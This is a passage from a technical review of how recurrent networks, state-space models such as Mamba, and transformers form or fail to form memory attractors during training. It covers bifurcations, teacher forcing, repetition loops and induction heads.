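However, the design also changes the time constants. If the weights that control a are near zero, as they may be early in training, a is close to 1 and so is the unit's multiplier. With a = 1, c = 0 and no input, a state of 0.5 is still about 0.05 after 600 time steps. With a = 0.9, it would be about 10⁻²⁸. The unit therefore starts close to the bifurcation, where signals fade slowly even before a second stable state exists. Training the same unit while capping a at 1 would show how much the second state contributes.

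### Preventing bifurcations when fitting data

Gradient clipping and the low-rank correction of Hazelden and Shea-Brown limit the oversized steps that a bifurcation can cause, but the network still crosses it. Generalized teacher forcing instead changes how the network runs during training. The method serves to reconstruct a dynamical system from measurements, where the data indicate roughly what the hidden state should be at every time step. Before each update, it replaces the network's state z with a mixture:

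(1 − α) z + α z̄

where z̄ is the state inferred from the data and α lies between 0 and 1.

Eisenmann and colleagues proved conditions under which generalized teacher forcing with strength α prevents a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, in which a fixed point or cycle runs off to infinity and the gradient explodes. Let r = ‖A‖ + ‖W‖, where A and W are the network's weight matrices. This sum limits how much one update can stretch a small difference between two states. If r is at most 1, any α strictly between 0 and 1 is enough. If r is larger, the guarantee requires α to exceed 1 − 1/r, a threshold of 0.2 for r = 1.25 and 0.5 for r = 2.

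The mixture weakens the network's dependence on its own past by multiplying each Jacobian by 1 − α. The stretching factor is therefore at most (1 − α)r, which the condition keeps below 1. For a single unit with multiplier m, a weight's effect on the settled state is c/(1 − m) without the mixture and c/(1 − (1 − α)m) with it, where c is the immediate effect. At m = 1 and α = 0.1, the mixture makes this effect 10c instead of infinite.

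The guarantee applies while the data are part of the update. If training raises the unit's multiplier to 1.05, the unit diverges without the data, but forcing with α = 0.1 keeps it stable by reducing the effective multiplier to 0.945.

Eisenmann and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a ten-unit network that learned to reproduce a cycle. With ordinary training and gradient clipping, the loss jumped sharply several times at bifurcations. With forcing at α = 0.1, it fell smoothly to a much lower value. This is a single example. Forcing also gives the network information about the correct state at every step, so avoiding bifurcations may not account for the whole improvement.

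The result is compatible with the benefits of adding attractors. A network that reproduces a measured signal needs to keep the dynamics it has already learned, and a fixed point that diverges to infinity can destroy them. A memory task usually specifies only the final answer, so training has to find which hidden states should represent each item during the delay. Teacher forcing would require someone to supply those states, which are the memory that training is meant to produce. The theorem also allows other bifurcations, including the border collisions through which a ReLU network can gain stable states.

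In *Preventing Gradient Explosions in Gated Recurrent Units*, Kanai, Fujiwara and Iwamura (2017) identified a condition under which a small change in a GRU's parameters abruptly changes its dynamics, and constrained the weights during training to avoid such changes. Their method prevented exploding gradients and improved accuracy in modelling language and polyphonic music.

For a task with a long delay, preventing a bifurcation could also prevent the network from forming a memory. One example is a single GRU unit with no input or biases, recurrent weight w and both gates fixed at one half. Its multiplier at zero is 1/2 + w/4, which reaches 1 when w = 2. At w = 3, the unit has two stable states, at about −0.86 and 0.86. Keeping w below 2 would prevent the gradient from exploding at the bifurcation, but the unit could never store a bit.

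## Whether the account holds for state-space models

A state-space model updates its hidden state with a linear rule. Its nonlinear steps occur only between layers or in gates that depend on the input. This linear rule cannot have two isolated attractors, whatever its weights. Mamba, a widely used state-space model for language, works this way.

Designers accept the linear rule because it makes training fast. Two successive updates, h → a₁h + u₁ and h → a₂h + u₂, combine into one update of the same form, with multiplier a₂a₁ and input a₂u₁ + u₂. A computer can therefore use a parallel scan, which merges neighbouring updates in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. According to *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025), the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, so 1,024 time steps take roughly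 ten rounds. Two tanh updates do not combine into a single tanh update, so this shortcut does not work for them.

### The one-fixed-point argument

The simplest case has one unit:

h(t+1) = a h(t) + u

Under constant input u, a fixed point satisfies h = ah + u, which gives h\* = u/(1 − a) unless a = 1. If a is between −1 and 1, every starting state converges to this point. If a = 1, the unit has no fixed point when u is nonzero, and every state is a fixed point when u is zero.

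The tanh unit gained a second stable state because its curve bends and can cross the line y = x three times, whereas a straight line can cross it only once. Changing a or u can move the fixed point or change its stability but cannot add another. As a rises through 1 with u above zero, the fixed point goes to infinity. This is the degenerate transcritical bifurcation in the proofs of Eisenmann and colleagues, and it creates no memory state.

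Only slow decay remains. The gap between two starting states is multiplied by a at every time step, so at a = 0.99 it halves in about 69 steps.

With many units, the fixed points solve (I − A)h = u, where A is the recurrent matrix. If no eigenvalue of A equals 1, there is exactly one solution. Otherwise there are either no solutions or a whole line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set of them. If P and Q are both fixed points, every point on the line through them is also a fixed point, so neither is isolated. The same reasoning applied to k updates at once rules out separate stable cycles. *Learning to Dissipate Energy in Oscillatory State-Space Models* (2025) points out that without a bounding function such as tanh, the eigenvalues fully determine how the hidden state evolves.

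### Gates that depend on the input

In Mamba, the multiplier changes from one token (a word or part of a word) to the next. Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, use a simplified version with the update

h(t) = (1 − g) h(t−1) + g v

where v depends on the current token x, and the gate g = σ(w·x) lies between 0 and 1. The vector w is trainable and σ is the logistic function.

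The gate depends on the token but not on the previous hidden state. If the same token repeats, g and v stay constant, and the one-fixed-point argument applies. If the tokens vary, the distance between two hidden states that receive the same sequence is still multiplied by 1 − g at each step, wherever they started.

Such a model can still store some tokens and mostly ignore others. A token with g = 0.99 replaces nearly all of the old state. If filler tokens have g = 0.001, 61% of the stored value remains after 500 of them. But σ never reaches zero, so the value eventually fades. *Parallelizable memory recurrent units* (De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for all gated networks whose gates do not depend on the past state and always let in some new input. A GRU is not subject to this limit because its update depends nonlinearly on its previous state.

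### Stacked layers and feedback

Stacking layers does not by itself add attractors. Under constant input, the first layer settles at its only fixed point, so its output becomes constant. Each later layer then receives constant input and settles in turn. The nonlinear steps between layers affect where the model settles but not how many fixed points it has, as long as the multipliers stay below 1.

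During a trial of limited length, however, the gates of a later layer can respond to the fading activity of earlier layers. A stack of layers can therefore compute much more from fading activity than a single layer can.

A multiplier above 1 is another exception. With a multiplier of 1.1, a state of 0.01 grows to about 138 in 100 steps, and a state of −0.01 falls to about −138. The state never settles, but a later layer that rescales its input could still recover the original sign. Most designs prevent this growth by keeping every multiplier below 1 in magnitude.

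Feedback from outputs to inputs matters more. When a language model generates text, each word it chooses becomes its next input, and the choice is a nonlinear step. A model that has learned to repeat the last word could write "yes" forever or "no" forever, so the complete loop has two stable patterns. The one-fixed-point argument therefore holds only when the model reads a given sequence. Feedback also affects training. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025) showed that otherwise identical linear networks follow markedly different learning trajectories depending on whether their outputs influence their later inputs.

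### How a linear network learns to remember

Since a linear network cannot form separate attractors, training has to lengthen its memory by moving multipliers towards 1. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, worked out how gradient descent does this. Their continuous-time network receives noise and must output a running total that forgets old input at rate c\*, so a small c\* requires a long memory.

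If the initial weights are small, learning has two phases. First, the input and output weights align with each other while the recurrent weights strengthen along the same direction. Then one eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix leaves the cluster of other eigenvalues and moves towards 1 − c\*, the value that gives the required decay rate. In a simulated network of 250 units, this eigenvalue closely followed the predicted path.

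After alignment, two numbers describe the network: its decay rate c and the common scale s of its input and output weights. The loss is

L = s⁴/(2c) − 2s²/(c + c\*) + 1/(2c\*)

Bordelon and colleagues also consider a simpler case with s fixed at 1. The table covers this case from c = 1 to the target c\* = 0.01, a time constant of 100.

| Time constant 1/c | Loss | Share of training time elapsed |
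|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 47.1 | 87% |
| 10 | 36.8 | 99.85% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% |

About three quarters of the loss disappears in the last 0.15% of training, yet the network has a single stable fixed point throughout. A plateau followed by a sudden improvement is therefore not evidence that a new attractor has formed, as Haputhanthri and colleagues also found in nonlinear networks. The calculation assumes infinitely small training steps. With steps of equal size, training would need at least about 58,000 of them, because with fewer it would overshoot by a growing amount near the target.

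Bordelon and colleagues call the finished network a detuned line attractor. The network's state drifts slowly along a line that would consist entirely of fixed points if the eigenvalue were exactly 1. The line can hold a continuous value for a while, but it has no separate stable states for discrete items. For a target that combines three time scales, several eigenvalues leave the cluster, then collide and separate during training in ways that the theory does not yet describe.

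*Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks* (Proca, Dominé and colleagues, 2025) studies discrete-time networks that produce an output only at the end of a sequence. Under the paper's assumptions, the network splits into independent parts. In each part, an input that arrived k steps before the end has weight m bᵏ in the output, where b is the recurrent multiplier and m is the product of the input and output weights. Summing or averaging the inputs requires weighting them equally, so b must be 1. The sum also requires m = 1, while the average of T inputs requires m = 1/T.

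Networks trained on four inputs reached these values. The adding network also worked on sequences of up to 100 inputs, but the averaging network did not. With b = 1 and m = 1/4, its answer for 100 inputs would be 25 times too large. Its memory is as good as the adding network's, so an error on long sequences doesn't necessarily mean that a memory has faded.

If b starts below 1, the factor bᵏ also weakens the learning signal from early inputs, so the network learns about recent inputs first and may never learn to remember. In experiments by Proca and colleagues, training left b near zero when the last input predicted the answer much better than the earlier ones did. As they made the earlier inputs more important, the final value of b jumped. They were comparing finished networks trained on different tasks, so this jump is not a bifurcation during training.

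Noise is a further obstacle, because a linear memory cannot correct errors. Noise builds up variance in a slowly decaying state in proportion to 1/c, so a state with a time constant of 100 accumulates 100 times as much as one with a time constant of 1. In *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) added noise to a network much like that of Bordelon and colleagues. They found that learning favours the less noisy directions of the state space, and that strong enough noise can prevent learning altogether if the loss also penalises large input and output weights. With a leak rate of 1, a target decay rate of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, their equations imply that small initial weights shrink to zero once the noise variance per unit of time exceeds about 16 in every direction.

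### Why longer memories are harder to adjust

In the recurrent unit h(t+1) = λh(t) + x(t+1), the hidden state h is very sensitive to the multiplier λ when λ is near 1, even if gradients cannot explode. Each change in λ affects every update, and a longer memory retains the effects of more updates. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024) analysed this problem in *Recurrent neural networks* and called it the "curse of memory", a phrase that earlier work had used in a different context.

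The table gives root-mean-square values for independent random inputs with variance 1.

| λ | Steps for a memory to halve | Size of h | Change in h per unit change in λ | Sensitivity after two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2.3 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 7.1 | 500 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 22 | 15,800 | 0.71 |

The state's sensitivity grows with the 3/2 power of memory length, so a memory ten times as long makes the state about 32 times as sensitive. Hazelden and Shea-Brown derived the same exponent for trial length in nonlinear networks at a bifurcation, though they summed the sensitivity over a whole trial. However, no new fixed point appears in the linear unit.

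Many state-space models already include the corrections in the last column. One multiplies the input by √(1 − λ²), which keeps the size of h constant. The other trains a number ν, with λ = exp(−exp(ν)), so that equal changes in ν change λ less and less as λ approaches 1. Together they keep the sensitivity nearly constant for independent inputs, but they work less well if successive inputs are correlated. If λ is complex, the state also becomes more sensitive to the angle of λ as the magnitude of λ approaches 1, which these corrections do not fix.

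Zucchet and Orvieto tested these ideas by training 64-unit networks to imitate a 10-unit linear teacher. A linear recurrent unit (LRU), a simple state-space model with both corrections, learned long memories far better than a fully connected linear network, despite having about a tenth as many parameters. Most of the advantage came from the LRU's nearly diagonal recurrent matrix. In a diagonal matrix, each multiplier is a separate weight, so the Adam optimiser can take small steps for the sensitive ones and larger steps for the rest. In a full matrix, every weight affects all the multipliers.

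Zucchet and Orvieto assume a constant λ in their formulas, so the formulas do not strictly apply to Mamba. They still expect Mamba to show the same general behaviour, because its recurrent matrix is also diagonal.

### What training does to Mamba's gates

Shandirasegaran and colleagues analysed gradient descent in a single Mamba block followed by a two-layer network. The gate vector w starts at zero, so g = 1/2 and the stored state halves with every token. The tokens are noisy copies of a set of features. Two of these features determine which of two classes a sequence belongs to, and the rest are filler.

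What the gates learn depends on the task. If the class is the one whose feature appears more often, w grows in the direction of the class features, so the model writes those tokens into its state more strongly. In another task, each sequence contains two copies of each class feature, and the class is the one whose copies are closer together. Training on this task mainly pushes w away from the filler features, so the model ignores filler and keeps what it has stored. For example, if w·x for filler falls from 0 to −5, the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 0.993, and the memory lasts about 100 times as long.

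In this second task, the upper bound on the number of training steps roughly doubles with each extra token between the two relevant copies. The initial gates halve the state at each token, so the bound fits the familiar pattern in which a short initial memory weakens the learning signal across a delay. The theorems show that training creates useful gates in a simplified model with synthetic data, but not that it creates attractors.

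Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of attractor in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*. They hold the weights constant and follow each token's vector from layer to layer, so depth takes the place of time. Under certain conditions on the weights, nearly all starting vectors converge exponentially to the direction of the first token or its opposite. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, a trained language model, the concentration on the first token increased with depth.

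The first token sets the attractor in this theorem, so sequences that start with different tokens have different attractors. The proof depends on properties of the weights, whether or not training produced them, and the experiments examine a model that has already been trained. The result therefore gives little information about how a model learns to store an item over time.

None of these studies tracks a state-space model's fixed points across saved checkpoints, as Haviv and colleagues did for slow points in GRUs and LSTMs. The argument that multipliers and gates take over the role of attractors rests on theory and small experiments. A checkpoint study could test this argument by recording how the gates respond to filler tokens as performance at long delays improves.

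### Holding a state and updating it

Some tasks require a model to keep changing what it stores. One is tracking whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of 1s, which a linear unit can do by multiplying its state by −1 at each 1 and by 1 at each 0. Mamba's multipliers lie between 0 and 1, so it cannot use this solution.

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved a broader limit on how these models can update a state. Their main example is combining a long series of permutations, as when following cups that someone keeps shuffling. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, common state-space models with a fixed number of layers, including Mamba, cannot do this for sequences of every length. The result does not concern how long a model can hold a state.

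The difficulty is easiest to see with diagonal matrices, because their product is the same in any order, while the result of a series of shuffles depends on the order. Full matrices can represent shuffles but require much more computation. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* states that the computation in a parallel scan grows with the cube of the number of units for full matrices and in direct proportion for diagonal ones. For 64 units, full matrices take about 262,000 operations and diagonal ones take 64. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that letting inputs multiply hidden units is a natural way to represent how a state changes.

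With these richer matrices, the update is still linear in the hidden state. It can move a stored value without shrinking it, but it cannot return a disturbed value to one of several isolated attractors.

### Nonlinear cells that train in parallel

De Geeter and colleagues tried to combine several stable states with parallel training. They began with a cell like the bistable one of Vecoven and colleagues and asked where its state would settle if it could update indefinitely between two inputs. The answer is a hysteresis curve like that of the tanh unit, which they replaced with a simple rule:

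- If the size of the input signal is at least a threshold β, the state becomes +α or −α, according to the signal's sign.
- If it is smaller than β, the state stays as it was.

Both the signal and the threshold are trainable functions of the input. If a weight change moves the signal from above the threshold to below it, the unit can hold two values under that input instead of one. This resembles crossing the saddle-node border of the tanh unit, but the switch is abrupt and the true gradient is zero on both sides. During training, De Geeter and colleagues use the gradient of a smooth curve instead of the true gradient.

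The cell can use a parallel scan because its rule is still linear in the previous state. The multiplier on that state is 0 when the cell writes and exactly 1 when it holds, and a multiplier of 1 is the exception to the one-fixed-point argument. The cell stores discrete values because it can write only two, but its rule does not restore a disturbed state. If noise moves a held state from α to 1.1α, the rule copies 1.1α forward, whereas an earlier form of the rule in the same paper would return the state to α. Researchers have developed the cell for analogue circuits, where a bistable component can restore the state.

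Writing to a unit also erases its old state completely, which blocks the gradient. In *Improving the Performance and Learning Stability of Parallelizable RNNs*, Brandoit, Fyon and colleagues (2026) fixed this by keeping a fraction ε of the old state during each write. On MNIST digits presented one pixel at a time, raising ε from 0 to 1 increased the accuracy of networks with 32 units per layer from about 30% to 96% and made the results depend much less on the initial weights. Brandoit and colleagues attribute the improvement to the restored gradient, but raising ε also increases the number of values a unit can hold, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

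At ε = 1, each write adds or subtracts α, so the state can hold any whole multiple of α. Brandoit and colleagues call these values stable attractors. But the multiplier is then 1 whether the cell writes or holds, so without a physical circuit, a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks. Their cells did better than ordinary state-space models at holding discrete items, but worse at smoothly combining inputs over time.

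*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez et al., 2026) removes the restriction to linear recurrences. The method starts with a guess for all the hidden states of a sequence, approximates each nonlinear update by a linear one around the guess, solves the resulting linear recurrence in parallel, and repeats until the states stop changing. Classical recurrent networks trained this way performed competitively with modern architectures. Such networks can have several isolated attractors, and training could create them through the same saddle-node and pitchfork bifurcations as in a tanh unit. Parallel training would not make those bifurcations easier to cross, because it computes the same gradients faster.

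## Whether the account holds for transformers

A transformer can use a token from thousands of positions earlier without holding anything in an attractor. As the model generates text, each layer keeps vectors for every token so far, and attention takes a weighted average of them to predict the next token. These vectors don't change as the text grows, so the model doesn't have to carry a fact from step to step in a fixed-size hidden state.

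In a transformer, a stored fact risks being diluted by other tokens rather than decaying. Suppose one relevant token has an attention score s points higher than each of n filler tokens. Its share of the attention is eˢ/(eˢ + n). With s = 5, this is 60% among 100 fillers and 13% among 1,000. To keep a 90% share as the fillers increase from 100 to 1,000, s needs to rise only from 6.8 to 9.1. By contrast, a recurrent network with a multiplier below 1 loses a stored difference exponentially fast.

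The learning signal can also reach an early token through a transformer's layers instead of through one Jacobian for every time step in between, so it doesn't have to shrink exponentially with the delay. The conflict that Bengio and colleagues found between robust storage and trainability therefore doesn't arise in the same form.

In standard attention, computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Durstewitz and colleagues suggest that a continuous attractor could serve the same purpose as a long context window with far fewer resources.

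Attractors can still exist in processes where a transformer repeats an operation. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) distinguishes three such processes and explains why the classical theory fits each imperfectly.

| Process | State | Example of an attractor | Why the theory fits imperfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | All the text so far | A phrase that the model repeats endlessly | The text keeps growing, so the state never returns exactly |
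| Depth | The vectors for all tokens at one layer | Vectors that further layers leave unchanged | There are only about 6 to 100 layers, usually with different weights |
| Training | The weights | A minimum of the loss | The data and the learning rate change during training |

When a transformer generates text or passes activations through its layers, the repeated map is one the model has learned. During training, the repeated map is the optimiser's update rule, so an attractor is a set of weights, not a memory state.

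### Generated text that returns as input

Feedback from output to input can create attractors in state-space models, as a linear unit with the update h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + u illustrates. For any fixed sequence of inputs u, every starting state converges to the same trajectory. But if feedback sets u to +1 when h is positive and −1 when h is negative, the unit has two stable states, at 2 and −2.

Ribeiro and colleagues saw a related effect in their recurrent networks for predicting Wikipedia text. During training, each network received the actual previous word of the article, but when generating text it received the word it had just rated most probable. The stable LSTM, which by construction has only one fixed point under constant input, then fell into a repeating cycle, usually after more than 600 words. The orthogonal network also fell into a cycle, sometimes within 100 words. The ordinary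 LSTM behaved chaotically, which the researchers consider desirable here because it avoids repetition.

Training did not select these cycles, because the network never ran on its own output during training. A cycle is a memory of the earlier text only if different texts lead to different cycles.

Transformers fall into many different cycles. Farid used two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, to continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens each, always choosing the most probable next token. In each model, 37 of the 40 continuations ended in a cycle. GPT-2's cycles were 4 to 53 tokens long, and its hidden states also converged. The distance between a state and its counterpart one cycle earlier fell from 51% of the states' typical size in the first cycle to 1.3% in the twelfth. It then stayed near 1%, because the growing text keeps changing the map slightly.

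Random sampling can take the model out of a loop. The chance of leaving depends on the gap between the score of the token that continues the loop and the scores of other tokens, divided by the sampling temperature. In GPT-2, the smallest gap in a cycle rose from a median of 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth. With only one other token to choose from and a temperature of 0.5, that would reduce the chance of leaving at that point in the cycle from 33% to 0.07%. But the gap levelled off in most loops, so the model would eventually escape them through sampling, which makes them more like slow points than true attractors.

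Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which can make it impossible to leave a repetition loop. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, analysed top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9, no alternative remains. In their tests on eleven models, 71% to 100% of the repeated passages were locked in this way through the last ten repetitions, compared with none when the threshold was removed.

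*Circular Reasoning* (2026) attributes the persistence of loops to attention. As repetitions fill the recent text, the model attends to them more, which makes further repetition more likely. In an experiment by Farid, raising the temperature whenever a loop appeared reduced the share of GPT-2's texts that looped from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts remained repetitive. This supports the idea that the text itself sustains the repetition.

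The clearest evidence for bifurcations comes from a version of generation without random choices. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes a pretrained transformer that receives the average of all token vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities, instead of a chosen token. This makes the loop a deterministic map with a continuous state. The paper proves that the full transformer map has attracting periodic orbits. It also reports period doubling and the slowing expected near a saddle-node bifurcation, the effect that produces ghosts in recurrent networks.

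A transformer in a loop can therefore have true attractors, and they can appear and disappear through familiar bifurcations. However, the weights were constant, and Farid notes that the bifurcations came from changing the temperature and steering the model's activations. The studies of repetition loops also used trained models, so they don't show when during training the loops became possible. Running the same prompts through Pythia's public checkpoints could show this.

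### Layers as repeated maps

An ordinary transformer applies a different map at each layer, so it has no single map whose fixed points we could count. Theorists have proved that in simplified models that use the same attention rule at every layer, the token vectors gather into clusters, and in the simplest cases into a single cluster. This would be bad for memory, because tokens that share a vector can no longer be told apart.

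Trained transformers don't necessarily behave this way. Farid measured how closely GPT-2's token vectors pointed in the same direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random weights, the alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the simplified models predict. In the trained model, it began at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

Farid also followed the effect of small disturbances across eleven checkpoints of Pythia-70M. Training made individual layers amplify disturbances more, but the directions that successive layers amplified most became less aligned. Amplification over the whole stack therefore changed much less, and settled within the first 3% of training. The study measured sensitivity in the most amplified direction but didn't identify any fixed points.

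Looped transformers are closer to recurrent networks because they apply the same block of layers repeatedly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that their attention patterns become fixed as the loop stabilises. It attributes this convergence to normalisation and to feeding the original input back in at every pass. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that the vast majority of tokens in such models eventually reach a fixed point. It proposes models that keep updating until they are close to one, instead of stopping after a set number of passes.

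A discrete memory requires at least two stable states under the same input, so convergence alone doesn't show that a looped model has such a memory. Some looped models start from a random state, so this is easy to test by running the same input from many starting states and counting the distinct final ones. Repeating the count across checkpoints would show whether training adds attractors.

### The optimiser as the dynamical system

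Gradient descent is itself a repeated map, with the weights as its state. Near a minimum with curvature λ, each training step with learning rate r multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − rλ, the same factor as in Hazelden and Shea-Brown's analysis. When rλ exceeds 2, the factor is below −1 and the minimum becomes unstable. The weights may then alternate between two values, as in a flip bifurcation.

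Farid tested how this works in a small transformer with one block, two attention heads and vectors of 32 numbers. It learned to predict the next symbol in sequences from a random process with 12 symbols. Every training step used all the data, so irregular behaviour could not come from random batches. Farid tried 56 learning rates between 0.02 and 4 and repeated the sweep with three random seeds that changed both the data and the initial weights.

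For each seed, 48 of the 56 learning rates trained successfully, but none of these runs settled at a fixed point. Farid removed the slow downward trend from the last 400 losses and calculated the correlation between each loss and the next. A correlation of −1 means the loss alternates perfectly between high and low.

| Learning rate | Median correlation in the three seeds |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | −0.99 to −0.97 |
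| 0.05 to 0.3 | −0.95 to −0.92 |
| 0.3 to 1 | −0.74 to −0.68 |
| 1 and above, excluding runs that diverged | −0.66 to −0.32 |

The loss alternated almost perfectly at low learning rates and became less regular as the rate rose. At the end of training, the largest curvature was typically about 7% above the stability limit of 2/r, even though the learning rates spanned two orders of magnitude. Training evidently adjusts the curvature to the learning rate, so runs with small rates were no further from instability than runs with large ones.

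The boundary between success and divergence was uneven. With one seed, every run at a rate of 2.04 or more diverged. With another, a run at 1.68 diverged while one at 2.47 trained successfully. Farid doesn't claim a full sequence of period doublings, because 400 losses on a drifting curve are too few to detect longer cycles.

Closer analysis of 26 runs showed that the one-dimensional description is too simple. Two to six directions exceeded the stability limit at once, and the steepest direction changed almost completely from one step to the next.

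These bifurcations differ from those that create memory states in a recurrent network. They occur when a change in the learning rate makes a set of weights unstable, which can also happen in a feedforward network with no memory. The experiment therefore shows that the optimiser can have bifurcations, but it provides no evidence that a transformer acquires attractors as it learns.

### Circuits that form suddenly

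In transformers, the closest parallel to attractor formation is the sudden appearance of induction heads. An induction head is an attention circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. After the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C. This lets the model learn a pattern from its input without changing its weights, an ability known as in-context learning.

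In 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed language models through training and found that induction heads formed within a narrow window. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) places the window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In-context learning improved sharply in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump.

Removing a head from a trained model shows only that the model needs it, not that the head's formation caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. With this change, one-layer models gained in-context learning that they otherwise never developed, and the transition came earlier in deeper models. Recurrent networks likewise learned faster when researchers supplied suitable memory states in advance.

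Reddy (2023) reproduced the sudden transition in a minimal model, and later work has made the theory more exact. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that when a modified transformer is trained on a simple task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional part of weight space. Their experiments showed that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head. The time until it appears grows with the square of the context length, so a context ten times as long takes about 100 times as much training. This growth is steep, but much slower than the exponential loss of signal in a contractive recurrent network.

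Recurrent networks and transformers can both show a long plateau followed by rapid improvement, with much of the change concentrated in a few directions. But as in linear recurrent networks, this pattern doesn't require a new attractor. For example, a feedforward model y = abx can learn y = x by minimizing the loss ½(1 − ab)². If both weights start at 0.01, each has almost no gradient until the other has grown. Under continuous gradient descent, the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.46 in the first three units of time, then to below 0.002 in the next three. The model has no recurrent state, so it can't have formed a memory attractor.

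In this example, the plateau comes from a saddle in the loss surface at a = b = 0. The weights leave the saddle slowly, but the surface never changes. Theories of this type may explain some plateaus in transformers, but *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) cautions that existing results assume simplified attention and extremely small initial weights.

The vocabulary can make the parallel seem closer than it is. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" interchangeably for the appearance of the heads. None of these terms implies that anyone has found a change in the fixed points of a learned map. Yang's *Feature Lottery?* (2026) does describe the emergence of concepts as a pitchfork bifurcation, but the bifurcation occurs in a clustering model that passively probes the network's output,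 not in the network's own map.

Farid proposes a test that could connect circuit formation to a bifurcation of the training process. Near many bifurcations, a system recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and last longer. If induction heads form through such a bifurcation, these larger, longer fluctuations should appear in the loss or the size of the gradient before the heads form. A positive result would be evidence only about the optimiser's dynamics. To show that a transformer had gained a memory attractor, researchers would have to freeze the weights at successive checkpoints and look for new stable states in generation or in a looped block.
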